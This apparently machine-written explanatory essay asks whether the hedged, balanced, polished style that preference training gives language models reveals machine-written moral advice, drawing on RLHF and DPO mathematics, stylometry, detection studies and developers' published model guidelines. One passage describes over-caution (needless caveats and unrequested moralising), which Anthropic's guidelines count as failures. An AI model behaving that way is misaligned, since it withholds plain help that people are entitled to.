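# Whether the trained writing style of AI models gives away machine-written moral advice

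## What preference training, moral advice and stylistic evidence are

Large language models are computer programs that write text in response to requests. The best known are ChatGPT, from OpenAI, and Claude, from Anthropic. People ask them moral questions as well as practical ones. Suppose a woman writes to an internet forum about her brother, who wants her to help him hide a debt from their parents. Within minutes, a stranger replies in four orderly paragraphs. The stranger acknowledges that loyalty to a brother and honesty towards parents both matter, suggests that she talk to her brother first, and adds that she may be the only one who can judge how much her family can bear. She finds the reply thoughtful but a little smooth, and wonders whether a person wrote it.

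A reply of this kind is moral advice, meaning text that tells someone what they ought to do, or whether an act is wrong, and gives reasons. She might suspect that a language model wrote it because it is hedged (it uses wording that weakens commitment, such as "may" or "it depends"), balanced (it presents the considerations on several sides) or polished (its prose is error-free, orderly and evenly structured). Plenty of counsellors and newspaper columnists write like that too, so these features alone don't show that a model wrote the reply. But the way companies build language models gives her some reason to suspect one. Developers train the models on judgements of which answers are better, and if the judges keep favouring one style, the model may come to use it everywhere. That style would then be a stylistic fingerprint, a pattern of wording, structure or tone frequent enough in one source's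 text to help identify that source.

### How a model learns to answer

Developers begin training with a network whose internal numbers are random. They feed it very large collections of text and adjust the numbers until the network is good at predicting each next piece of text from what came before. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the resulting network a base model and says it is generally not yet suited to practical use. A base model continues text, and the most likely continuation of a request is not always an answer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-3, an OpenAI base model, for a short story in French about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece. GPT-3 produced more requests for stories, about other characters.

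In the next stage, the model learns to imitate good answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and trained GPT-3 on about 13,000 requests paired with such answers. A model that has gone through this stage, and usually the one after it, is called instruction-tuned.

The next stage, preference tuning, trains a model towards answers that human or AI raters prefer. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the contractors rank several of the model's answers to the same request instead of writing their own. A second program, the reward model, learns from these rankings to predict which answer the contractors would prefer. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model. Ouyang and colleagues used this method to train InstructGPT, and contractors preferred the answers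 of its largest version to those of a GPT-3 of equal size about 85 per cent of the time.

RLHF is only one kind of preference training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a group of methods descended from direct preference optimization (DPO) that adjust the language model directly on the ranked answers, without a reward model. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers can also use another language model instead of people to judge the answers, which is easy to do on a large scale but may pass the judge's biases on to the new model. The same textbook notes that companies usually repeat these steps and keep revising the preference data, the safety policies and the reward models.

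Any writing style rewarded in the InstructGPT project reflected the tastes of a small group of paid contractors, who followed instructions written by OpenAI's researchers. The contractors were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time.

### Identifying authors by habits of wording

Stylometry means identifying authors by measurable habits of wording. Its most famous case concerns *The Federalist*, a series of essays that Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison published anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the United States Constitution. Hamilton and Madison both later claimed to have written the same 12 essays, and historians disagreed for generations about who was right. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, set out to settle the dispute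 by counting words.

Hamilton and Madison wrote in the same complicated, oratorical style, and their sentences averaged 34.55 and 34.59 words respectively, so sentence length could not distinguish them. Words tied to the subject didn't help either, because any writer will use "war" often in an essay on the armed forces. Moral advice will likewise use "loyalty" and "honesty" when the dilemma involves them. Prepositions, articles and conjunctions, which a writer uses at much the same rate on any topic, did distinguish the two men. Hamilton used "upon" about three times in every thousand words, and Madison used it about once in six thousand.

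Mosteller and Wallace began with 165 candidate words and kept 30. For each essay, they calculated how much more probable its word counts were if Madison had written it than if Hamilton had, and combined the results into odds. They checked the method on 98 papers of known authorship, and under the more cautious of their two statistical models, the odds favored the correct author for all 98. The odds favored Madison for all 12 disputed essays, most of them overwhelmingly. The weakest result, for No. 55, was still 80 to 1 after they adjusted for the method's known tendency to exaggerate. In a parallel analysis, they chose and weighted their words on about half of the known papers and tested them on the rest, because words picked to separate one set of texts nearly always do worse on a new set. Lists of telltale "AI words" face the same problem.

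They also saw that editing can distort the evidence. The book edition they worked from had dropped an "upon" that appeared in the newspaper text of No. 58. Restoring the word cut the odds for Madison from roughly 66 million to one to about 4 million to one. The evidence for Madison was still strong, but a similar change in a short text would leave too little evidence to identify the author. They conceded that their odds assumed one man or the other had written each essay. If Hamilton had drafted the essays and Madison had heavily revised them, the calculation would not apply, though they thought this unlikely.

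The woman on the forum is in a much harder position. Mosteller and Wallace had essays of 900 to 3,500 words, two candidates, and a large body of writing by each. Even Hamilton's "upon", their best single clue, would be missing from more than half of all 200-word passages by Hamilton, assuming his average rate and the standard formula for rare events. Their task was also attribution, deciding which particular author wrote a text, whereas she is attempting detection, deciding whether the writer was a machine or a person, and that person could be anyone who might have answered her.

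### The moral Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed judging machines by whether an interrogator can tell their conversation from a human being's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, the usual threshold is that an average interrogator should have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questions. Allen, Varner and Zinser adapted the idea to ethics in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000). In their moral Turing test, the conversation is limited to moral questions, and the machine passes if the interrogator cannot tell which party it is. They also considered a version in which the interrogator reads paired descriptions of what a person and a machine did, with identifying details removed.

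Both versions could fail a machine for answering too well, because the interrogator would notice if it was more patient, more consistent or more considerate than people usually are. Gerdes and Øhrstrøm (2015), in *Issues in robot ethics*, take up the converse worry that a machine that passed might be no better than the people it resembled, when we would want more from it than ordinary human fallibility. Allen, Varner and Zinser therefore proposed a comparative moral Turing test. The judge says which of two answers is morally better, without having to say which is the machine's, and the machine passes if its answers do at least as well as the human ones.

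Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that the moral Turing test examines only talk. Someone can be very good at saying that helping others is right and never help anybody. This seems a fair objection to treating the test as proof of moral agency. It matters much less for moral advice, because the reader receives only words.

Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran a version of each test with American adults and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since surpassed. The participants rated GPT-4's answers above the human ones on almost every quality, then identified them as machine-written more often than chance would predict. One pair of answers concerns a man who robs a passer-by at gunpoint for drug money. The human writer complains that he "robbed a hard-working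 person of their money just to feed his addiction". GPT-4's answer cites "a violation of the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy" and then discusses the cycle of addiction and harm. It is polished but doesn't hedge, and it opens by declaring the act wrong. Armed robbery is an easy case, and a family quarrel might have drawn a softer answer, but a reader who looked only for hedging would not have identified this answer as machine-written.

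### Accuracy, false positives and AUROC

Researchers report detection success in several ways, and the figures are easy to misread. For example, a detector might score ten forum replies from 0 to 100, where a higher score means "more like a machine". Five of the replies are by a machine and score 90, 80, 75, 60 and 30. The other five are by people and score 70, 40, 20, 10 and 5.

If the detector's owner treats every reply scoring above 50 as machine-written, the detector catches four of the five machine replies and wrongly flags one of the five human ones. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right, here eight out of ten, or 80 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts wrongly called machine-written, here one in five, or 20 per cent. If the owner raises the cut-off to 72, the detector catches only three machine replies but no longer flags the human reply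 that scored 70, so its writer is not wrongly accused. Accuracy is still 80 per cent, but the false positive rate falls to zero.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen machine text above a randomly chosen human text. It does not depend on a cut-off. A value of 0.5 amounts to guessing, and 1 is perfect. The ten replies make 25 pairs of one machine text and one human text, and the machine text scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 22 divided by 25, or 0.88.

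None of these numbers gives the chance that a machine wrote a flagged reply, because that also depends on how common machine-written replies are. If the detector, with its cut-off at 50, performed equally well on a forum where machines wrote 100 of 1,000 replies, it would flag 80 of those 100 and 180 of the 900 that people wrote, so most of the flagged replies would be human. Its accuracy would be 80 per cent, while a detector that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 90 per cent.

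### Three separate claims

The suspicion on the forum combines three claims: that machine-written moral advice can be distinguished from human advice, that the difference comes from preference tuning rather than another stage of training, and that readers notice it in ordinary conditions. Any of these can be false while another is true. Evidence for one is often quoted as if it supported all three, so the evidence has to be judged against each claim separately.

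Whether machine-written advice can be told apart from human advice depends partly on which humans wrote it. The human answers in the study by Aharoni and colleagues came from undergraduates in an introductory philosophy course, and the researchers chose the best ones. They also told GPT-4 to stay within 600 characters, because its answers had at first been much longer than the students'. A difference that remains after this matching is more impressive, but it is still a difference between GPT-4 and some good students, and an advice columnist's answers might be harder to tell from GPT-4's.

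Testing the claim about preference tuning requires comparing the same model before and after that stage. Ouyang and colleagues give a suggestive example, in which they asked two models what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3 answered that the pumpkin would pull the ball in because it was a strong magnet. InstructGPT answered that nobody could accurately predict the outcome and listed the factors that might affect it before saying that the pumpkin might break. The researchers suspected that they had partly caused this hedging by instructing contractors to reward "epistemic humility", so that the reward model learned to score hedged answers higher. Their explanation is plausible, and they knew what instructions they had given. But they hand-picked the questions and compared a base model with a finished one, so the example answers that the contractors wrote,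 or the pretraining text mixed back in during the last stage, could also have contributed.

Researchers can make better comparisons when developers publish a model's intermediate versions. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers released its weights, the numbers that make up the network, from every major stage of training. A researcher can give each version the same family dilemma and see at which stage the even-handed tone appears, though the earliest versions will need carefully worded prompts to produce an answer at all.

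Ordinary readers can miss differences in style that a word count detects. In the Federalist dispute, Hamilton's and Madison's writing could be told apart, yet interested, learned people disagreed for decades. Experiments can also overstate how well readers detect machine writing. When the participants of Aharoni and colleagues tried to identify GPT-4's answer, they saw two answers side by side and knew that a computer had written one of them. The woman on the forum has a single reply and no such warning. An earlier question in the same survey comes closer to her situation. Before mentioning computers, the researchers asked who had written the passages and offered high school students, undergraduates, philosophy graduate students or "some other source" as options. They deliberately left computers off the list so that anyone who named one would have thought of it unprompted. But participants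 were still asked to think about authorship, which someone reading for help with a brother's debt may never do.

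## How preference training changes a model's writing

A rater comparing two replies to the woman on the forum may only slightly prefer the smoother one, but preference tuning can turn that slight preference into a strong habit in the model. The arithmetic behind this is simple. It is harder to establish how much of a finished model's style comes from preference tuning, because developers also train the model on example answers, and many published comparisons cover both stages together.

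### From rankings to probabilities

In RLHF, the reward model has to turn the raters' rankings into numbers. Developers usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between the two answers' rewards:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)), where gap = reward of A − reward of B

If the reward model gives both answers the same score, it predicts a 50 per cent chance that a rater will choose A. If it scores A 2 points higher, it predicts 88 per cent. For each ranked pair, the developers compute a loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the chance the reward model gave to the answer the rater chose. The loss is 0.13 if the chosen answer scored 2 points higher than the other and 2.13 if it scored 2 points lower. The developers then adjust the reward model to minimise the average loss. When raters disagree about a pair, the average loss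 is smallest if the predicted chance equals the share of raters who chose A, so a narrow majority produces a small gap between the scores.

The developers next tune the language model to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, which is usually the one trained on example answers. Without the penalty, the tuned model could drift into strange text that the reward model overrates because nobody ever ranked anything like it. For a single request, let q(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, p(y) the probability that the tuned model gives it, and r(y) its reward. The developers look for the p that maximises this sum over all possible answers:

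Σ p(y) × [r(y) − β × log(p(y) / q(y))]

The first part is the average reward. The second is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far p has moved from q. The developers choose β, and a small β makes movement cheap. The best possible p is

p*(y) = q(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rewrite the sum in terms of p*. It becomes β log Z minus β times the divergence of p from p*. The first term does not depend on p, and a divergence is never negative, so the sum is largest when p equals p*.

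Tuning therefore multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. An answer that the starting model would never give stays at zero, however much raters would have liked it. The odds between any two answers change by a factor of exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards, so a small gap can change the odds greatly when β is small. DPO skips the reward model but works towards the same trade-off. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) describes it as maximising an implicit reward under the same kind of constraint.

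### A small preference for certain words

Juzek and Ward (2025) looked for such small preferences in scientific English in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They took 9,853 abstracts from the medical database PubMed, all from 2020, before ChatGPT existed, and gave the first half of each to two versions of Llama 3.2-3B, a small model from Meta, to continue. The Base version had not been tuned as an assistant, while the Instruct version had been tuned through imitation of example answers, DPO and some further adjustments.

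Instruct used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words and Base 0.6 times, an increase of about 8,300 per cent. The exact percentage means little, because Base used the word only once or twice in 2.3 million words. Other increases are based on more data. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9 per million, and "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than Base, 813 were also more common in its text than in the real second halves of the abstracts. A few of the 814 had nothing to do with style. "Radar", for example, was more common because several abstracts were about radar and Instruct's text stayed closer to the subject.

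Juzek and Ward then tested whether raters like these words. They had Instruct write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords, and discarded any version that was too long or too short, or that contained notorious words such as "realm". They chose 30 pairs of equal length from the rest, in which one version had many of the words that had increased and the other had few. They recruited 400 people, 90 per cent from Africa and the others from Southeast Asia, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. Each participant saw 20 pairs and said which version in each was better.

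Juzek and Ward excluded 46.8 per cent of the participants, most of them for failing attention checks, which left 4,039 usable ratings. Participants chose the version rich in the listed words 52.4 per cent of the time. In a chi-square test, the probability of so uneven a split arising by chance was below 1 per cent. But that test assumes the ratings are independent, and these were not, because each participant gave up to 20. Juzek and Ward also fitted a regression that allows for this, and its estimate was again 52.4 per cent. However, they tested whether the estimate differed from zero, when they should have tested whether it differed from 50 per cent. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the result is only one and a half standard errors above an even split, which is not statistically significant by the usual standard.

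The design was also limited because participants were judging research summaries, many of them quickly, and Juzek and Ward could not reproduce the conditions in which paid raters work. The result also did not hold for "nuanced", the most conspicuous word. When the richer version contained it, participants chose that version only 46.6 per cent of the time, against 54.5 per cent in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterwards, and suggest that the word may have put people off because it stood out. If raters dislike "nuanced", their preferences can't explain why Instruct uses it so much.

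Suppose raters prefer the richer version 52.4 per cent of the time. The reward gap is then log(0.524/0.476), or about 0.096. If β is 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the richer version against the plainer one by exp(0.096/0.05), or about 6.8. If β is 0.02, it multiplies them by about 120. A model that started out writing the richer version 10 per cent of the time and the plainer one 90 per cent of the time would end up writing the richer version 43 per cent of the time with β at 0.05, and 93 per cent with β at 0.02. At the lower β, a very slight preference among raters would therefore be enough to make the model write the richer version nearly every time.

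This example is only an illustration, because the two values of β are assumptions and real training may stop well short of the optimum. The two versions also differed by a set of words, so the factor applies to the whole set and not to "underscore" or any other single word. The formula also magnifies uncertainty. Within two standard errors of 52.4 per cent, the factor for a β of 0.05 ranges from about 0.5, a decrease, to about 90.

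### A preference for the typical

Raters may also prefer an answer because it is familiar, which *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) calls typicality bias. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), which summarises the argument, raters tend to favour answers to which a base model already gives a high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Collecting more ratings would not remove the bias, because a reward model that matched the raters' preferences perfectly would reproduce it.

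Suppose such a bias adds a term to the reward, equal to α times the logarithm of the answer's starting probability. The formula for the optimum then raises each starting probability to the power 1 + α/β, before any other quality of the answer counts. If α equals β, the power is 2. Three equally good answers that began at 60, 30 and 10 per cent would end at about 78, 20 and 2 per cent, so the third would almost disappear even if nobody disliked it.

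Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy that needs no retraining. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the user asks for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee, and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. Simply asking for something unusual seems to work less well. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 44 models to name an unusual fruit. Durian made up 44 per cent of the answers and rambutan 34 per cent, so the request had replaced one set of common answers with another.

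Researchers had observed the narrowing before they had this explanation for it. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk and colleagues (2023) reported that RLHF makes a model's answers more alike, whether it answers the same request repeatedly or different requests. They also found that RLHF helped models handle unfamiliar inputs. Their work prompted a search for ways to keep this benefit while losing less variety. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes several, including a form of preference tuning that deliberately keeps good but rare answers in the training data and another that rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness.

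How narrow a model's answers are is separate from its style, since a model could give everyone the same advice in varied words. But the two are related, because a model with fewer ways of answering will repeat itself more, and a phrase helps identify a source only if it recurs.

### Comparing tuned models with base models

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) compares text written by models with text written by people. The researchers collected 12,000 English texts, ranging from academic articles to podcasts and film scripts, and took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each. They gave the first passage to six models, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the results with the original second passage. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 in two sizes, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini.

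Researchers counted 66 grammatical and rhetorical features catalogued by the linguist Douglas Biber. The instruction-tuned models used present participial clauses, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring", two to five times as often as people did. They used nominalisations, nouns such as "development" that derive from verbs or adjectives, one and a half to two times as often. The base models stayed close to human rates on both. Vocabulary followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate, and in 23 per cent of its passages, whatever the genre. A simple classifier using the 66 features could tell the Llama base models' writing from people's about 75 per cent of the time, and did far better with the tuned models. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

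This is good evidence that something after the base stage changes a model's grammar and vocabulary. Reinhart and colleagues attribute the change to instruction tuning, a term that here covers both imitation and preference tuning. They note that the companies have not documented their procedures well enough for anyone to be more specific.

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, disputes that tuning is responsible at all. Mahapatra asked 13 models for essays and counted 24 features, including bullet points, semicolons, hedging words and phrases such as "in conclusion". The score for each feature is its rate in the model's text divided by its rate in a large sample of human text, so a score of 1 means no difference. The table gives the average scores across all features for the four models that came in both a base and an instruction-tuned version.

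| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.08 | 104.60 | +1,194% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.97 | 10.87 | +174% | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.39 | 10.64 | −14% | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.94 | 6.98 | +138% | 0.46 |
| Mean | 6.85 | 33.27 | +373% | 0.47 |

No change is statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that preference tuning does not cause the "AI voice". He attributes the voice to the context in which people use the models. Training text contains all kinds of documents, but users mostly ask for explanations, which are full of headings and lists. Once a model has started a list, the most likely continuation is another item.

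The table does not support that conclusion. A high p-value means only that the data are compatible with no change, which is much weaker than showing there was none. Three of the four models moved further from human writing, and the mean change was a 373 per cent increase. Four pairs are also too few to support a firm conclusion. Even if all four had moved the same way, a simple test of direction would have given a p-value of 0.125, because chance alone produces such agreement one time in eight. Mahapatra does not say which test produced the published p-values.

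The averages are also fragile, because a feature that is very rare in the human sample can dominate them. OLMo's tuned version used headings at about 2,100 times the baseline rate, and headings account for more than four-fifths of its average score. Mahapatra measured OLMo against web text in which headings were roughly 800 times rarer than in the baseline for the Llama and Mistral models. Against that baseline, OLMo's headings would have scored about 2.6. Similarly, for the one model whose score fell, the phrase "delve into" accounted for about 60 per cent of the base version's score.

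The comparison also does not isolate preference tuning. Mahapatra describes only the two Llama models as having gone through RLHF, but *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists DPO among the OLMo model's training stages, so at least three of the four tuned versions had some kind of preference tuning. All of them also had other training. The Mistral comparison uses different versions of the model, 0.3 for the base and 0.2 for the tuned one.

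The point about context is better than the statistics. All 15 of Mahapatra's requests called for expository essays, on topics such as remote work and renewable energy, while the human samples mixed every kind of writing. People writing such essays would also use headings and "in conclusion" more often than people do in general. Researchers studying moral advice face the same problem and should compare a model's replies with human advice rather than with web text in general.

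Context cannot easily explain what Reinhart and colleagues found, however, since their base and tuned models continued the same passages, and both were compared with the original author's next 500 words. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) used a similar design in five genres and kept only continuations of about the same length as the human one. It measured how much of each text matched a huge collection of pre-2023 writing word for word. In every genre the human text matched most, the base model's text less and the tuned model's least, although the differences were weaker for opinion pieces, the genre closest to moral advice. Only the tuned models had received their requests in chat format, which could account for some of the gap. But when Anand and colleagues gave three pairs of base and tuned models identical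 raw text, detection software still flagged the tuned versions more often, by 31 to 90 percentage points.

Tuning can also remove a habit. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, counted em dashes in essays by 12 tuned models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.62 per thousand words, compared with an average of 3.23 in a sample of published human essays. Meta's tuned Llama models used none. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49, so Meta's tuning eliminated a mark that many readers take as proof of machine writing. Freeburg attributes both increases and decreases in em dash use to RLHF, but had only one base model to compare, and that comparison again can't separate the effects of imitation and preference tuning.

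### Separating imitation from preference tuning

The Allen Institute for AI publishes a copy of its OLMo and Tülu models after each stage of training. The models go through imitation training, then DPO, and finally reinforcement learning that mostly rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to math problems.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed two lines of OLMo 3 through these stages. The Think line learns to reason at length before it answers, and the Instruct line learns to answer directly. They drew 16 answers to each request, across 15 tasks, and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. In the main part of Parikh's study, 105 models had to give one-word answers to requests such as "Name a tree", to which 95 per cent of the answers were "oak". Parikh then put the same requests to OLMo and Tülu models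 at each stage and calculated, in bits, how surprising their answers were, based on how often the 105 models gave them. A drop of one bit means that the answers are, on average, twice as common among the other models.

| Model and measure | Base | After imitation | After DPO | After final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B Think: variety of meaning, % of base (Karouzos and colleagues) | 100 | 38 | 34 | 38 |
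| OLMo 3 7B Instruct: variety of meaning, % of base (Karouzos and colleagues) | 100 | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B: surprise, bits (Parikh) | 5.88 | 2.44 | 2.18 | 2.15 |
| OLMo 3 7B: surprise, bits (Parikh) | 5.82 | 3.74 | 3.36 | 3.26 |
| Tülu 3 8B: surprise, bits (Parikh) | 8.69 | 5.62 | 5.75 | 5.92 |

In every row, the largest change comes with imitation. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) reports the same for open-ended questions, where models gave very similar answers even before DPO began. Anand and colleagues found that the internal pattern they link to AI-sounding prose was generally strongest after imitation, though later stages added to it in some genres. These results cast doubt on the argument of Juzek and Ward, who assumed that imitation does not contribute to the overuse of words and attributed the difference between Base and Instruct to preference tuning.

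In one of Parikh's examples, preference tuning weakened a model's habit of choosing a favourite word. Asked to "pick a word", the 105 models chose "serendipity" 46 per cent of the time. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B never chose it in 199 attempts. After imitation training it was the model's most common answer, at 14 per cent, but DPO cut that to 7 per cent and the final stage cut it to 2 per cent.

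Part of the first step is learning to answer at all, which Parikh allowed for by looking at the probabilities the models gave to possible answers. The base models already ranked the overall favourite first among the handful of most popular answers in 56 to 68 per cent of categories, compared with 17 per cent for guessing. Imitation did not raise that share, so for one-word answers it seems mainly to have made the models settle on choices they already favoured. One-word answers cannot show whether a hedged or even-handed tone develops in the same way.

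Preference tuning still reduces variety in some models. In the Instruct line of OLMo 3, DPO removed 23 per cent of the base model's variety, against 4 per cent in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the training data, since the Think line had little variety left to lose by then. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) also found that the effect depends on the training recipe. Zephyr, which was tuned with DPO on a single dataset, gave essentially the same answer all ten times to 4 per cent of questions. The figure was 0.5 per cent for Tülu 3, whose developers used a broader mixture of data and corrected for raters' liking for long answers, and zero for Tülu 3 after imitation alone. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked other habits that Tülu 3 had picked up from its example answers. It found that DPO and the final training stage strengthened some and weakened others, with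 no clear pattern, but generally did not remove them.

Karouzos and colleagues found that the tuned models' answers converged on the same content, while their vocabulary stayed as varied as before or became more varied. The Think line lost 78 per cent of its variety in conversations on contested values, the task in these studies closest to moral advice. Such a model might give the woman on the forum the same advice in different words every time she asked, and checking for telltale words would not reveal the repetition.

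Even a clean division between the training stages would not show where a habit first arose, because developers now often take their example answers from other models. The OLMo 3 Think line learned from answers by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line's examples came partly from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which OpenAI had already tuned on human preferences. If OpenAI's raters favoured a certain style, OLMo could have acquired it by imitation before anyone ranked OLMo's own answers. To find out how much of the style comes from other models' answers, researchers could train one copy of a base model on examples written by people and another on examples written by a preference-tuned model, then compare the two before any further preference tuning.

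## How developers choose the voice in which a model gives moral advice

Before example answers and rankings can teach a model its manner, someone has to decide what a good answer looks like. The contractors who ranked InstructGPT's answers followed instructions from OpenAI, including one to reward "epistemic humility". OpenAI and Anthropic have since published much longer accounts of how their models should behave. Both cover moral questions and show that part of the even-handed manner is deliberate policy.

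### OpenAI's rules for moral questions

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in the *Model Spec* (2025), a public document it revises every few months. The October 2025 version contained detailed style rules that the company dropped a year later. Under that version, a model asked a moral question, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, should generally describe the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. OpenAI made an exception for fundamental human rights violations, so a model should state clearly that slavery is wrong. It also warned against false neutrality. If a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should say yes, and calling the question complex breaks the rules.

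One of OpenAI's examples resembles the exchange on the forum. A user who is no longer sure about a boyfriend asks, "Should I break up with him?" OpenAI approved a reply that begins "Only you can decide what's right for you" and then asks when the feelings started to change. It rejected a reply that said yes, because that answers the question for the user. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added this guidance in October 2025 to discourage emotional reliance on chatbots. The stranger on the forum similarly told the woman that she may be the only one who can judge how much her family can bear. Counsellors say such things too, but a model that says them may be following its developer's guidance.

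OpenAI treated uncertainty about facts separately from reluctance to share views on values. A model that gives an opinion should present it as subjective, not as uncertain. For questions with right answers, OpenAI ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. How much hedging this ranking produces depends on how much better each outcome is than the next, which OpenAI did not specify.

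Suppose a confident right answer scores 4, a hedged right answer 3, no answer 2, a hedged wrong answer 1 and a confident wrong answer 0. If the model has a probability p of being right, a confident answer scores 4p on average and a hedged one 1 + 2p. The model does best by answering confidently when p is above 0.5 and by not answering when p is below 0.5, so it never gains by hedging. If a confident wrong answer scores −4 instead, a confident answer averages 8p − 4, and hedging is best when p is between 0.5 and about 0.83. A developer that penalises confident mistakes more heavily will therefore get a model that hedges more, even if no rater likes hedged prose.

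OpenAI also asked for well-organised answers with correct spelling, grammar and punctuation, in the tone of a colleague rather than a close friend. It told models to avoid excessive hedging, such as "there's no one-size-fits-all solution", and never to be preachy when refusing a request. Avoiding preachiness sometimes leads to balanced advice. When a user asks whether to adopt a dog or buy one from a breeder, the approved reply gives the advantages of both. OpenAI rejected a reply that argued for adoption because its moralistic tone might alienate people with good reasons to use a breeder.

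Most of these rules were only defaults. A company that built a product on the model could instruct it to oppose affirmative action, and the model was then supposed to do so bluntly. OpenAI acknowledged that the person reading the answer might not know about the instruction. A one-sided answer is therefore poor evidence that a person wrote it.

### The revision of October 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The company explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI retired most of the detailed style guidance, and models should now adapt their style to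 people's preferences.

OpenAI kept objectivity as a stronger default. Users and developers can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one because it guesses that the user wants to hear it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Under the new version, the model should still help people reflect without deciding for them. It might point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it should not treat its prediction of the user's eventual choice as a decision already made. Mowshowitz regretted the removal of guidance such as "love humanity" and "be curious", and objected to OpenAI calling it style.

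If OpenAI's models start to follow the new version, their formatting and stock phrases should vary more between users, but the models should still give balanced answers to contested questions. This may take some time, because OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the document (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

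Anthropic calls its equivalent document a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on rules of action. On contested moral questions, however, the two companies want much the same behaviour. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who must serve people across deep moral and political divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information on such questions and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. If a user asks for its view, Claude may decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one.

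Anthropic limits this reticence mainly to questions on which reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Its example is the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, it wants Claude to answer plainly, even if the answer is unwelcome. Anthropic also counts needless caveats and unrequested moralising as failures of over-caution, and it wants Claude to be tactful without being deliberately vague.

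Hiding a debt from one's parents is not a hot-button issue, so the constitution seems to leave Claude free to tell the woman on the forum that she shouldn't help her brother do it. A model that followed the constitution well might therefore sound less even-handed than the stranger did.

### How a written trait becomes a habit

Developers have to turn a published document into training data before it can change a model. *Claude's Character* (Anthropic, 2024) describes one way of doing this, called character training. Researchers write a list of traits in the first person. One example is a trait of looking at things from many perspectives while being willing to disagree with views that seem unethical, extreme or mistaken. Claude generates user messages relevant to a trait, such as questions about values. It then writes several answers to each message with the traits in view and ranks them by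 how well they fit the traits. Anthropic trains a reward model on these rankings and uses it to tune Claude.

This is still preference tuning, but the rater is a model and the standard is a written trait. As with human raters, a slight preference for answers that mention another point of view can become a strong habit in the trained model. So even if evidence shows that balance comes from preference tuning, it may also be company policy. To find out whether the policy matters, researchers need to change the written traits and keep the starting model the same.

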